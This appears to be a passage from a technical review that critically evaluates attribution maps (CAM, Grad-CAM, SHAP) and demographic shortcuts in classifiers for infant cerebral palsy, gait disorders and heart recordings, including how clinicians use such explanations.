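*Opening the Black Box*, the doctoral thesis combining this group's three studies, summarizes the result as worse than random. That is true of most of the PGI values. But for writing, the PGI intervals for CAM and the random ranking overlap at every shift, and CAM had the better PGU throughout. For jumping up, small shifts barely changed the output, so they couldn't distinguish a good map from a bad one. The only clear failure is the PGI for jumping up at 80 cm.

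Even that failure may reflect the random ranking more than CAM. If a program picks k joints at random, the joints it leaves out are also a random set, so over all values of k, a random ranking should have nearly the same area for PGI and PGU. Here the areas were 5.47 for PGI and 1.15 for PGU. The program may have used the same or a similar "random" ranking for many recordings, and that ranking may have happened to start with joints that matter. Averaging over many new random rankings would show whether this explains the difference.

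Pellano and colleagues concluded instead that faithfulness measured through the output is unreliable for this network and that stability is more dependable. CAM did far better than random on stability, scoring 174 against 1,228 (lower is better) for joint positions in the writing recordings at 2.5 cm. But if a faithfulness test doesn't work, stability can't replace it, because stability measures something else.

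### The infant ensemble

The model of Groos and colleagues, which predicts cerebral palsy from infant videos, got a more favourable result. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *When a baby's small movements have big consequences* (2026), its makers first trained a tracker on about 20,000 frames in which they had marked body points by hand. An automatic search then chose the ten network designs. Groos and colleagues set the decision threshold to match the roughly 70% sensitivity of trained human observers. At that threshold, the model had a specificity of 94.1%, against the observers' 88.7%. Its overall accuracy was 90.6% against their 85.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). An older machine-learning method with hand-picked movement features reached 72.7%.

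Pellano and colleagues tested the maps on 160 five-second windows, 24 from infants with cerebral palsy and 136 from infants without it. They shifted body points by 1% of the infant's height, or about 6 mm for a 60 cm baby, and made 50 altered copies of each window. The tests took about an hour per window on one graphics processor.

| Metric | Better if | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
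| PGI | higher | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.701 |
| PGU | lower | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| RIS, position | lower | 39.3 | 39.2 | 145.8 |
| RIS, velocity | lower | 3.6 million | 2.9 million | 18.6 million |
| RIS, segment length | lower | 14.0 | 14.6 | 53.5 |
| ROS | lower | 26,379 | 41,401 | 100,283 |
| RRS | lower | 22.5 | 24.2 | 99.1 |

Both maps scored better than the random ranking on every metric. The margin is wide for stability, but PGI is only about 12% higher than random. If the area counts each body point as one step, altering the top-ranked points changed the predicted risk by an average of 4.4 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 3.9 with a random ranking. The maps were better at identifying points that have little effect on the prediction, with a PGU 24% to 30% below random.

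Pellano and colleagues report that the differences from random are highly significant (p < 0.005), but their tests probably overstate the certainty. Their t and p values for CAM against Grad-CAM are consistent with about 3,000 independent observations per method (160 windows times 19 values of k), which wrongly treats the 19 results from each window as independent. The confidence intervals for PGI overlap widely (0.786 ± 0.137 for Grad-CAM and 0.701 ± 0.130 for random), but all the methods used the same windows, so comparing them window by window might still show a reliable difference.

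Which map is better depends on the metric. Grad-CAM was more stable with respect to velocity, and CAM was more stable with respect to segment length and the network's internal scores. On this basis, Pellano and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for finding signs of cerebral palsy in the speed of movement. One number in the millions is weak support for that recommendation. A body point that shifts by the same amount in every frame keeps its velocity, apart from small effects of later rescaling. The metric therefore probably divides by a number close to zero, which would explain its size. Similarly, Grad-CAM's ROS reached 3.9 trillion, plus or minus 7.7 trillion, in one of the ten designs because the output had barely changed.

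Results also varied between individual networks. On PGI, Grad-CAM beat the random ranking in nine of the ten designs, and CAM did so in eight. In the tenth design, both maps did worse than random, so a good result for an ensemble doesn't hold for every network in it.

### Changing speed and range of movement

A fixed shift tests only the effect of a body point's position. *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, the group's 2025 study, instead altered the infants' recorded movements. The researchers took 493 windows that the ensemble confidently rated as high-risk and 493 that it confidently rated as low-risk. For each set, they used CAM and Grad-CAM to divide the joints into important and unimportant ones.

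They changed the speed by stretching or compressing a joint's path in time, so it passed through the same positions more slowly or quickly. Whole segments moved together, which kept the limbs at a realistic length. They changed the range by enlarging or reducing the angle a joint turned from frame to frame, again keeping bone lengths fixed. They took the typical speeds from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training recordings, but also tried a fifth of the slowing factor and five times the speeding-up factor. The fastest versions may therefore move faster than any baby does.

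CAM passed the perturbation test in low-risk windows. Slowing the joints it ranked as important, the arms and the right leg, raised the median risk from 0.02 to 0.20, while slowing all the others raised it only to 0.05. But slowing the joints Grad-CAM ranked as important, the right leg and hip, raised the median risk to 0.09, slightly less than the 0.12 from slowing the rest.

In high-risk windows, both maps highlighted the head, neck and shoulders. Changing the speed of those joints left the median risk almost unchanged at about 0.89. Speeding up the joints rated as unimportant cut the risk to between 0.36 and 0.15 when CAM was used to divide the joints, and to below 0.20 when Grad-CAM was used. Increasing the angles of these unimportant joints lowered the risk less, to about 0.5. Combining the two changes made the effects slightly larger.

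The maps did poorly on this test of faithfulness in the windows that would alarm a doctor, but several factors may partly explain the result. The unimportant set contained many more joints, so altering it changed more of the recording. A baby lying on its back also moves its head less than its limbs, and speeding up a small movement changes little. The model may use the position of the head, which changing the speed does not affect. The researchers say that their changes may have failed to capture head movement, or that the model may give more weight to the limbs.

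The low-risk result has its own weakness, because a joint counted as important there if its score for cerebral palsy was reliably low. A low score can mean either that the joint looked healthy or that the network ignored it, and these maps don't show which.

The experiment is more informative about the model than about the maps. Faster limb movement lowers the model's risk estimate and slower movement raises it, whichever map is used to choose the joints. A doctor could find that useful, but the researchers could have discovered it without any map by altering each limb in turn.

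### Masking the network instead of the baby

In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2024), a group with some of the same members, altered the network instead of the recordings. They used a related network for the same 557 infants, with 29 body points instead of 19. Each body point has a weight inside the network, and setting that weight almost to zero removes most of that point's influence. They did this to the points that SHAP ranked highest for cerebral palsy and compared the effect with doing the same to random points.

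| Points muted | Sensitivity, SHAP ranking | Sensitivity, random | Specificity, SHAP ranking | Specificity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.515 | 0.696 | 0.765 | 0.789 |
| 10 | 0.372 | 0.612 | 0.813 | 0.804 |

With ten points muted, the network had lost far more sensitivity under the SHAP ranking than under the random one. This is better evidence than the infant ensemble offers. But muting a single random point cut sensitivity from 0.944 to 0.728, a suspiciously large loss for one of 29 points. Muting inside the network raises the same problem as unfamiliar inputs. The network had never run with a muted point, so much of the loss may come from the muting itself.

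In *Choose Your Explanation*, Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024) used the same muting to compare SHAP with Grad-CAM. Both beat random muting on the infant data but ranked the body points differently. Grad-CAM's results also depended on the layer used. With a late layer that combines information over time, it identified body points whose muting made the AUROC fall sharply, especially after the fourth point. With the attention layer, which picks out important moments rather than body points, its results were erratic. The correlation between these two Grad-CAM maps was −0.13. A paper that doesn't name the layer therefore omits a choice that can decide whether the map passes the test. Tempel and colleagues add that muting body points may favour Grad-CAM, because muting and Grad-CAM both work on the body points inside the network, while SHAP works on the input measurements.

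### Electrocardiograms and networks with random weights

The most thorough test on another clinical time series used electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A heartbeat, like a stride, is a repeating curve that software can align and average. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) had 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then applied 12 attribution methods to recordings from 250 test patients and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

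To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highest-ranked 1% of data points with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise, and repeated this 30 times. Interpolation keeps the curve more realistic than zeros would. The lower the AUROC fell, the better the map had found the points that mattered:

| Method | AUROC after altering 30% of the points |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | about 0.50 |
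| Plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Altering the parts of the heartbeat that Grad-CAM marked as important, almost a third of it, had little effect on the networks' performance. This result is relevant to movement research because Grad-CAM is popular there, although the infant networks are built differently. SmoothGrad's success might come partly from scattering noise across the whole heartbeat, whereas Grad-CAM's coarse maps keep the noise in one stretch. Testing a random ranking with equally scattered points would show how much the scattering contributes.

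Arends and colleagues also compared the maps of networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. The correlation averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the heartbeat, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. But when the correlation is low, one network's map isn't enough evidence to claim a new sign of disease.

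Their remaining test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a study of image classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues. A program replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the map each time. This erases what the network learned, so the map should no longer resemble the original. Studies of image classifiers found that some methods produced nearly the same map anyway, which means that those maps mostly reflect the image rather than the model, even if they look convincing.

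The heart study ran this randomisation check on one network for atrial fibrillation. Maps from most methods lost nearly all correlation with the originals, but those from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network) kept some even when every layer was random. These three methods failed the check, including SmoothGrad, which ranked first for faithfulness and for agreement between networks. The results may be connected, because a map that partly follows the shape of the heartbeat will look similar for any network, trained or not.

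Passing the check proves little by itself. Grad-CAM's map changed with the weights, but it highlighted stretches that the networks mostly didn't need. Still, gait researchers could run the check on any trained classifier in an afternoon, and because it needs no altered recordings, it avoids the problem of impossible bodies.

### Nobody has tested the errors separately

None of these movement or heartbeat studies reports faithfulness separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and apparently no other movement study does either. The action-recognition study instead compared an easy action with a hard one, and the 2025 infant study grouped windows by predicted risk, regardless of whether the prediction was right.

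In their 2024 infant study, Pellano and colleagues used only the 126 correctly classified test infants. They excluded the 13 misclassified ones on the grounds that the stability metrics require the prediction to match the true label. But the formulas in their paper instead require the prediction to stay the same when the recording changes slightly. A wrong prediction can meet that condition as easily as a right one, and PGI and PGU don't require it.

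This gap undermines any comparison of maps between detected and missed patients. If the maps were faithful for patients the model classifies correctly but misleading for those it misclassifies, a difference between the two groups of maps would come from the attribution method, and a researcher would mistake it for the cause of the errors. An overall average would not reveal the problem. If the PGI were 0.10 above random for 126 correctly classified infants and 0.10 below random for 13 misclassified infants, the average for all 139 would still be 0.08 above random.

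Outside medicine, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scored eight attribution methods separately on right and wrong answers from a model that answers questions about images. In a test that removed the highest-ranked parts of the image, all eight did somewhat worse on the wrong answers. The best method scored 0.344 on right answers and 0.374 on wrong ones, where lower is better. In the opposite test, which added the highest-ranked parts back, three of the eight did better on the wrong answers. The differences were small, and they may not hold for a network that classifies infants' movements, which is a very different kind of model.

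Anyone who repeats this with a movement classifier will need a random ranking for each group, because the raw gap depends on how confident the model is. The action study showed this dependence, with the same 2.5 cm shift having a PGI of 2.08 for writing and 0.002 for jumping up. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so the gaps for errors could be larger even if the maps were no better. The maps should also explain the same class in both groups.

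Thirteen errors are too few for this, but Groos and colleagues have more. They split the 418 infants in their development data into seven parts and trained each design seven times, holding out a different part each time. If the error rate were the same as on the test set, the held-out predictions would contain about 39 more errors.

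## Audits of classifiers that rely on age, body size or walking speed

An attribution map can be faithful to a classifier that mostly detects old age or slow walking. Patients in gait databases are often older than the healthy volunteers, and both age and disease slow people down. Speed affects most of the timings that researchers compute from a walk. For example, a 1.3-metre stride at 1.3 metres per second takes one second, while a 1.2-metre stride at 1.0 metres per second takes 1.2 seconds. Slower walkers also keep each foot on the floor for longer. A classifier can therefore score well using these timings without detecting anything specific to a disease. Splitting the data by patient doesn't prevent this, because the patients in the test set are also likely to be older and slower.

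In *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, Wang, Xia and Zhang tried to measure how much these shortcuts contribute. They used the same public database as Krasteva and colleagues, which contains five-minute walks recorded with force sensors under the feet. The 63 people in the audit fall into four groups, which differ in much more than their diagnoses:

| | Healthy (16) | Parkinson's (15) | Huntington's (19) | ALS (13) |
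|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 35 | 68 | 47 | 62 |
| Median speed (m/s) | 1.33 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| Women | 88% | 33% | 68% | 23% |

### Gait features against five body measures

Wang and colleagues computed 37 features for each person. Nine were average timings, such as stride duration and steps per minute. Twelve described how much the strides varied, ten described how the rhythm changed over the walk, and six compared the left and right sides. The best of the four types of model they tried was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 500 decision trees. They tested it on each person in turn after training it on the other 62.

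For each group, they calculated the AUROC for telling its members from everyone else. The average was 0.832, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.759 to 0.904. When they shuffled the diagnoses and repeated the test 1,000 times, the highest result was 0.666. The forest clearly performed better than chance, but it put 25 of the 63 people in the wrong group.

The first audit was a demographic-only baseline, a model trained and tested in the same way as the gait model but given only age, sex, height, weight and body mass index. It reached an AUROC of 0.812, and its lead over chance was 94% of the gait model's. (The paper gives 97%, which seems to be the ratio of the raw AUROCs.) For Parkinson's disease, age alone reached 0.832, while the 37 gait features reached 0.699.

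A baseline should be built as carefully as the model it is compared with. Wang and colleagues first used a random forest for the five measures too, and got 0.751. A form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, raised the result to 0.812. If they had kept the random forest as the baseline, the gait model's lead would have looked four times as large.

Some entries for height or sex in the baseline's data are also probably wrong. The database lists 14 of the 16 healthy people as women, yet the group's median height is 1.83 metres. If such errors are more common in some groups than in others, they could help the baseline identify those groups and make the gait model look worse by comparison.

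Two models can also reach the same AUROC using different information. The baseline shows that 0.832 is weak evidence of disease detection in this database, but it doesn't show that the forest relies on age or body size. Testing that requires changing the forest's inputs.

### Adjusting, removing and matching

For the second audit, the researchers fitted a straight-line formula that predicts each gait feature from age and speed, using only the training data. They then kept the part that the formula could not predict:

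adjusted feature = measured feature − (b₀ + b₁ · age + b₂ · speed)

If a person's strides take 1.25 seconds and the formula predicts 1.20 seconds for someone of that age and speed, the adjusted value is the difference, 0.05 seconds. With all 37 features adjusted, the AUROC fell from 0.832 to 0.756. In the third audit, which removed the nine average timings, the AUROC was 0.755.

The two audits remove different things, although Wang and colleagues treat their agreement as two independent confirmations of the same effect. All twelve variability features correlate with speed, with a median strength of 0.57, even though the paper earlier describes the 28 remaining features as containing no information about speed. Adjusting these 28 features for age and speed lowered the AUROC further, to 0.703.

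Adjusting for walking speed also removes part of the effect of Parkinson's disease, because the disease itself slows walking. Age is a clearer case of a shortcut, because it is not a symptom. A classifier that relies on speed responds to something real about the patient, but a stopwatch would measure speed just as well, and the classifier might also flag someone who walks slowly because of a sore hip.

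The fourth audit matched the groups by age, which left seven people in each. The full model still reached 0.791, but the model without the nine timings dropped to 0.585, with an interval of 0.443 to 0.715 that includes chance level. Some of this drop may be due to the smaller sample. In random subsets of the database, the full model averaged 0.731 with 25 people and 0.777 with 34, so its 0.791 with 28 age-matched people is no worse than expected at that size. The full model may have kept its accuracy by using speed, which the researchers did not match.

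Huntington's disease was the exception, with an AUROC that barely changed after adjustment, from 0.812 to 0.804. The model without timings still reached 0.789 in the age-matched groups. The forest distinguished these patients mainly by irregular strides and a poorly organised rhythm, which earlier research had also described. This is the most promising result in the study, but it is based on 19 people and has not been replicated in a second group of Huntington's patients.

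### A second database, where speed replaced age

Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on a database of 63 people with Parkinson's disease and 47 healthy people, recorded with different sensors. The groups were close in age, with median ages of 67 and 63 years, but the patients walked more slowly, at 1.08 metres per second compared with 1.25 for the healthy people. The table gives the AUROC and its 95% confidence interval for both databases.

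| What the model received | First database (four groups) | Second database (two groups) |
|---|---|---|
| All 37 gait features | 0.832 (0.759–0.904) | 0.828 (0.738–0.902) |
| Gait features without the nine timings | 0.755 (0.669–0.836) | 0.825 (0.737–0.899) |
| All gait features, adjusted for age and speed | 0.756 (0.658–0.848) | 0.741 (0.632–0.836) |
| Age, sex, height, weight, body mass index | 0.812 (0.739–0.879) | 0.465 (0.355–0.579) |
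| Age and speed | 0.743 (0.651–0.822) | 0.743 (0.651–0.831) |
| Speed alone | 0.699 (0.603–0.786) | 0.746 (0.654–0.833) |
| Age alone | 0.697 (0.603–0.784) | 0.545 (0.433–0.663) |

On the second database, the gait model scored almost the same as before, but the five body measures were useless and walking speed alone came closest to the model's score. A developer who had learned from the first database to check for age would have missed this problem.

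The samples are too small to show how much the gait features add. In the first database, the gait model's lead over the five body measures was 0.020 (interval −0.086 to 0.120). In the second, its lead over speed alone was 0.082 (interval −0.023 to 0.189). Either lead could be zero or large enough to matter. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the intervals come from resampling finished predictions without retraining the models.

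Models trained on the healthy people and Parkinson's patients in one database also worked on the other, with AUROCs of 0.793 and 0.833. The models may still have relied on walking speed, because the patients walked more slowly in both databases and a model that used speed would transfer too. This makes the result weaker evidence for the classifiers than a test on outside data usually is.

Recording site was another potential shortcut in the second database, which came from two sites. The gait features predicted the site with an AUROC of 0.949. The diagnosis task was unaffected only because both sites had similar proportions of patients.

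### What the attributions added

The researchers used SHAP to explain the forest's predictions, calculating each person's SHAP values from a model trained on everyone else. The forest's inputs are summary features, not joints or moments in a stride, and it is not a deep network. The summary features make it an easy test case in one respect, because a clinician can understand "long stride time" more readily than a red patch on a curve.

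For each group, Wang and colleagues took the twelve features with the highest attribution and checked whether their direction agreed with the clinical literature. They could check 41 of the 48 features, and 37 of those agreed. By the standard of most gait studies, this would be good evidence that the model had learned the diseases.

Agreement with the literature was perfect for the healthy group, yet in the audits this group's AUROC fell the most after adjustment, from 0.927 to 0.727. Textbooks describe many patients as walking slowly and unsteadily, but many older people without any of these diseases also walk this way. A model that relied entirely on age-related slowing would therefore agree with much of the literature.

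The four disagreements were also misleading. They all concerned Parkinson's disease, where shorter stride times and more steps per minute counted as evidence for the diagnosis. These attributions made sense for separating Parkinson's from ALS, which the forest also had to do, because the ALS patients had the longest stride times in the database. They look wrong when Parkinson's patients are compared with healthy people, who step faster.

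SHAP correctly showed which diagnoses depended most on timings. The nine timings received 60.2% of the attribution for ALS and 19.6% for Huntington's disease, and removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.165 for ALS and 0.044 for Huntington's. However, the researchers had defined the feature groups before training, so they could have run the removal test without any attributions.

In the second database, the attributions would have been falsely reassuring. The timings received only 19.9% of the attribution for Parkinson's disease, and removing them lowered performance by 0.003. But adjusting all the features for age and speed lowered performance by 0.087, which suggests that the model got information about speed from other features.

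An attribution method can only divide the score among the model's inputs, and age and height were not inputs to the forest. If the forest used stride times as a proxy for age, the method would correctly attribute the score to stride times. Only data from outside the model, such as the participants' ages, can show what else stride times correlate with.

### A slow walker with Parkinson's disease

The forest made its most confident error on the Parkinson's patient mentioned earlier, whom it classified as having ALS. The five features that contributed most to the ALS score were all timings:

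| Feature | Patient's value |
|---|---|
| Time each foot spent on the floor | 0.962 s |
| Steps per minute | 87.7 |
| Stride time | 1.368 s |
| Time with both feet on the floor | 0.554 s |
| Time each foot spent in the air | 0.407 s |

The five findings in the list overlap heavily. Stride time is the time on the floor plus the time in the air, and steps per minute is 120 divided by the stride time in seconds. Together, the findings show little more than that this person steps slowly.

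The attributions were still useful because they gave a specific reason for the error, which a clinician could have checked against what they knew about the patient. Someone who knew that the patient had always walked slowly, or was tired that day, would have had grounds to distrust the prediction. The baselines describe a whole group of people, so they could not have given a reason specific to one patient.

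But when the researchers removed the nine timings and retrained the forest, it still classified the patient as having ALS. The paper's description of the error as "driven entirely by absolute-duration features" is therefore too strong. The retrained forest may have made the same mistake for a different reason, or detected the slow walking through the variability features. To find out which, the researchers could replace the patient's variability values with those typical of faster Parkinson's patients and check whether the prediction changes.

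This patient may not be typical of the people the forest misclassified, either. The forest assigned four of the fifteen people with Parkinson's disease to the Huntington's group and three to the ALS group. Across all 63 people, errors were not significantly related to age or speed, but the sample could easily be too small to detect such a relationship.

### Clustering maps to find unknown shortcuts

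Wang and colleagues knew which shortcuts to look for, but much of the work on attribution maps is motivated by the hope that the maps will reveal shortcuts nobody has thought of. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known success. The researchers applied LRP to a classifier of photographs and found that it highlighted a source tag in the corner of some horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out considerably weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the prediction to "horse".

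Looking through thousands of maps is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps. A program calculates a map for every image and links each map to its nearest neighbours. A common measure of the similarity between two maps, hᵢ and hⱼ, is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity score equals 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by σ. The program then uses the pattern of links to divide the maps into clusters, and a person looks at each cluster to work out what its maps have in common. The maps for horses formed clusters for horse and rider, for hurdles and for source tags. For aeroplanes, the researchers used SpRAy to find that a network was using the padding at the edges of the pictures, which they had missed when inspecting the maps by hand.

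The result depends on how many clusters the analyst chooses, a decision that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls critical. Gait data would add another difficulty, because everyone has a walking speed and slow walking changes the whole stride, whereas a source tag occupies one corner of some pictures. If a classifier uses speed in the same way for every patient, there may be no separate cluster to find. Researchers could still check whether the people in different clusters differ in age, sex or speed, if they have recorded those variables.

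Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on nine versions of five image datasets. On four versions, they could not get clusters good enough to label which images contained the shortcut. Those four included both versions in which the shortcut was a person's gender, which is closer to the problem in gait data than a source tag is. Some of the successes needed so much tuning that the researchers doubt anyone could repeat them without already knowing the shortcut. However, the datasets were deliberately difficult, with as few as eight training images in the rarest groups.

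Follicle size in one of these datasets is a good comparison for walking speed in gait data. The dataset contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a network classifies as early-stage or growing. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size is not the proper criterion. The network was 84.5% accurate overall but only 48.1% accurate in the worst of the four combinations of stage and size. Gait researchers could likewise report accuracy separately for healthy people who walk slowly and patients who walk fast, without using attribution maps.

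### When a highlighted shortcut is a false alarm

A map that highlights a source tag does not prove that the model relies on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first condition, on half of each in the second, which made it uninformative, and on no training pictures in the third. Networks trained under the first condition did rely on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative.

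All five attribution methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark for all three types of network. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the watermark's area received, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues used absolute values, so maps that keep positive and negative relevance separate might do better. The horse example still holds because the researchers also cut out and pasted in the tag, but the map alone would have been weak evidence.

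Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had found similar false alarms in X-rays and dog photographs, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then compared networks that relied on this cue with networks that did not. Maps could confirm reliance on a tag or stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained the cue. The maps were poor at showing reliance on the blur, and often highlighted a tag even when the network ignored it. Age and walking speed are probably more like the blur, since neither is confined to one part of the input.

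The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with attribution maps, even without a warning about shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective, because a 3 is not a rejection. But the median for a sound classifier stayed at 4 with the maps, so they did seem to make participants somewhat more suspicious of the classifier that used a shortcut. Warning participants about possible shortcuts didn't lower its rating further.

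*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Neither study settles whether this holds for gait. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and note that their findings may not apply to time series.

### Combining maps with other tests

Some newer methods compare many maps at once. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that summarising maps across a dataset can reveal shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of images. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) look for shortcuts that people can't see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. They train one model to predict sex and another to predict the disease from sex-balanced data. They then rank image regions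 by their importance to each of these models and to the classifier under test. If the classifier's ranking is more similar to the sex model's than the balanced model's ranking is, the classifier may be using sex as a shortcut.

Gait researchers could do the same with a model that predicts age or walking speed. They would still have to name the variable in advance and have enough data for a balanced model. Balancing the four groups by age in the first gait database leaves 28 people. A shared region is also only indirect evidence, since a model could use knee movement one way to estimate age and another way to detect a disease.

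Balancing the obvious variables may leave other shortcuts in place. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used brain scans from patients and healthy people matched by age and sex. Removing the skull from the images raised accuracy from 71% to 82%, and the maps then highlighted the edge of the brain. The researchers tested this by turning the scans into black-and-white shapes and retraining the networks, which were still 78% to 82% accurate. The networks evidently needed little more than the brain's shape. Like walking speed, brain shape is only partly a shortcut, because Alzheimer's disease does shrink the brain.

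A study of brain signals comes closer to movement data. In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from people who imagined moving their left or right hand after an arrow showed them which. Deep networks were more accurate on recordings that started when the arrow appeared than on recordings of the same length that started half a second later. The maps highlighted early activity towards the back of the head, most likely a response to seeing the arrow, suggesting that this response was the source of the extra accuracy. Comparing the two starting times provided a check that did not depend on the maps.

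The equivalent check for gait would be to record healthy people walking both at their normal speed and slowly. If the classifier flagged the slow walks, it would be relying at least partly on slowness, whatever the maps highlighted.

Demographic baselines require even less work. In the fall-risk study by Chu and colleagues, the 29 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 healthy people had similar average ages (64.8 and 63.8 years), but 16 of the patients were men, compared with two of the healthy people. Labelling every man as a patient would give a sensitivity of 55%, a specificity of 82% and an AUROC of 0.68 in this group. The difference in the proportion of men was not statistically significant, but a network trained on people's silhouettes could still use it.

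## Experiments on what clinicians do with explanations

Researchers can sort attribution maps by whether the prediction was right because they already know each patient's diagnosis. A clinician with a new patient must decide whether to believe the prediction using only the prediction and the map.

The map can help with this only if wrong predictions have odd-looking maps more often than right ones do. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 15% of patients, and a clinician finds the map plausible for 90% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 patients (the numbers are invented), the clinician would see:

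| | Plausible map | Implausible map |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction (850) | 765 | 85 |
| Wrong prediction (150) | 105 | 45 |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 12% | 35% |

When the map is plausible, the chance of an error falls only from 15% to about 12%. When it is implausible, the chance rises to about 35%, which is a useful warning, but nearly two out of three of these predictions are still right. With a two-class classifier, a clinician who reversed every prediction with an implausible map would correct 45 errors and create 85 new ones, lowering accuracy from 85% to 81%. Examining those 130 patients again would be better, but it would still miss 105 of the 150 errors, because their maps are plausible.

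Nobody seems to have measured these rates for a movement classifier. Clinicians may also respond to maps differently, for example by ignoring them or by trusting every prediction more because it comes with a map.

### Two gait experts and eight children

In *Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Rind, Unglaube and colleagues (2022) showed attribution maps to gait specialists. They trained a convolutional network on joint angles and ground reaction forces from 257 children with cerebral palsy. The network sorts each affected leg into one of four gait patterns, such as crouch gait (walking with bent hips and knees) or true equinus (walking on the toes). Their program, gaitXplorer, draws the curves of an ordinary gait report and uses a deeper colour where Grad-CAM relevance is higher.

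Two experts, with 29 and seven years of experience, looked at the maps for eight children and judged whether each map was plausible or suspicious. The researchers had chosen children whose left leg the network had classified correctly, but did not tell the experts this. The experts agreed that three of the eight left-leg maps were plausible and four were suspicious, and disagreed about the last one.

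If half of all correct predictions had suspicious maps, a suspicious map would be weak evidence of an error. In the example with 1,000 patients, 425 correct predictions would have suspicious maps. Even if all 150 wrong predictions had them too, only 26% of the suspicious maps would belong to errors. But eight legs are far too few to establish the rate, since four out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 84%.

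The experts were bothered more when the map failed to highlight something they expected than when it highlighted something they didn't. For true equinus, they expected it to highlight the ankle, which defines the pattern, but the network had relied more on the hip and knee. Rind and colleagues suggest that the experts expected the network to use every feature typical of a pattern, when it needed only some. Since joints move together, a network can classify a leg correctly without using the joint that a clinician would look at first.

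The experts accepted all three maps for jump gait, another of the four patterns, although these had much larger areas of high relevance than the other maps. Experts may be more likely to approve a map that highlights most of the stride, because it leaves out little that they hope to see. If so, asking for their approval would favour vague maps.

Two experts are enough to reveal a problem like this, but too few to show how common it is among gait clinicians. Both were also co-authors who had helped design the program. The study included no predictions the researchers knew were wrong, so it can't show whether the experts would have caught an error. It does suggest that maps can make clinicians distrust correct predictions.

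When using the program, the senior expert first read the curves, ignoring the colours, and decided on a gait pattern. He then compared the map with his own judgement. This order was sensible because it kept the map from influencing his first impression.

A later test, reported in *BioGait-VLM* (2026), used written explanations from a model that assesses walking videos. Four specialists compared its explanations with those of other models for 52 videos, without knowing which model had written which. The videos came from only six patients, all with spinal cord compression in the neck. The specialists preferred the new model's explanation in 36 cases, partly because it cited concrete measurements. But the test measured only preference, and a precise number can also make a wrong assessment more convincing.

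### A risk graph in an infant clinic

The developers of the infant cerebral palsy system that Groos and colleagues tested tried it in a hospital clinic. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the team for 18 months and watched three clinicians use the system with nine infants. The team had worked for years on attribution methods, including those that Pellano and Tempel tested, but had not managed to turn them into explanations that satisfied clinicians.

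At first the team showed only the overall risk. The first infant caused no discussion, because the system's assessment matched the clinicians'. The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the system put the risk at 1%. One clinician asked to see what in the video had led to that estimate.

The team responded with a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could replay the parts where the risk was high. For the third infant, whose overall risk was 8%, the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little without other signs.

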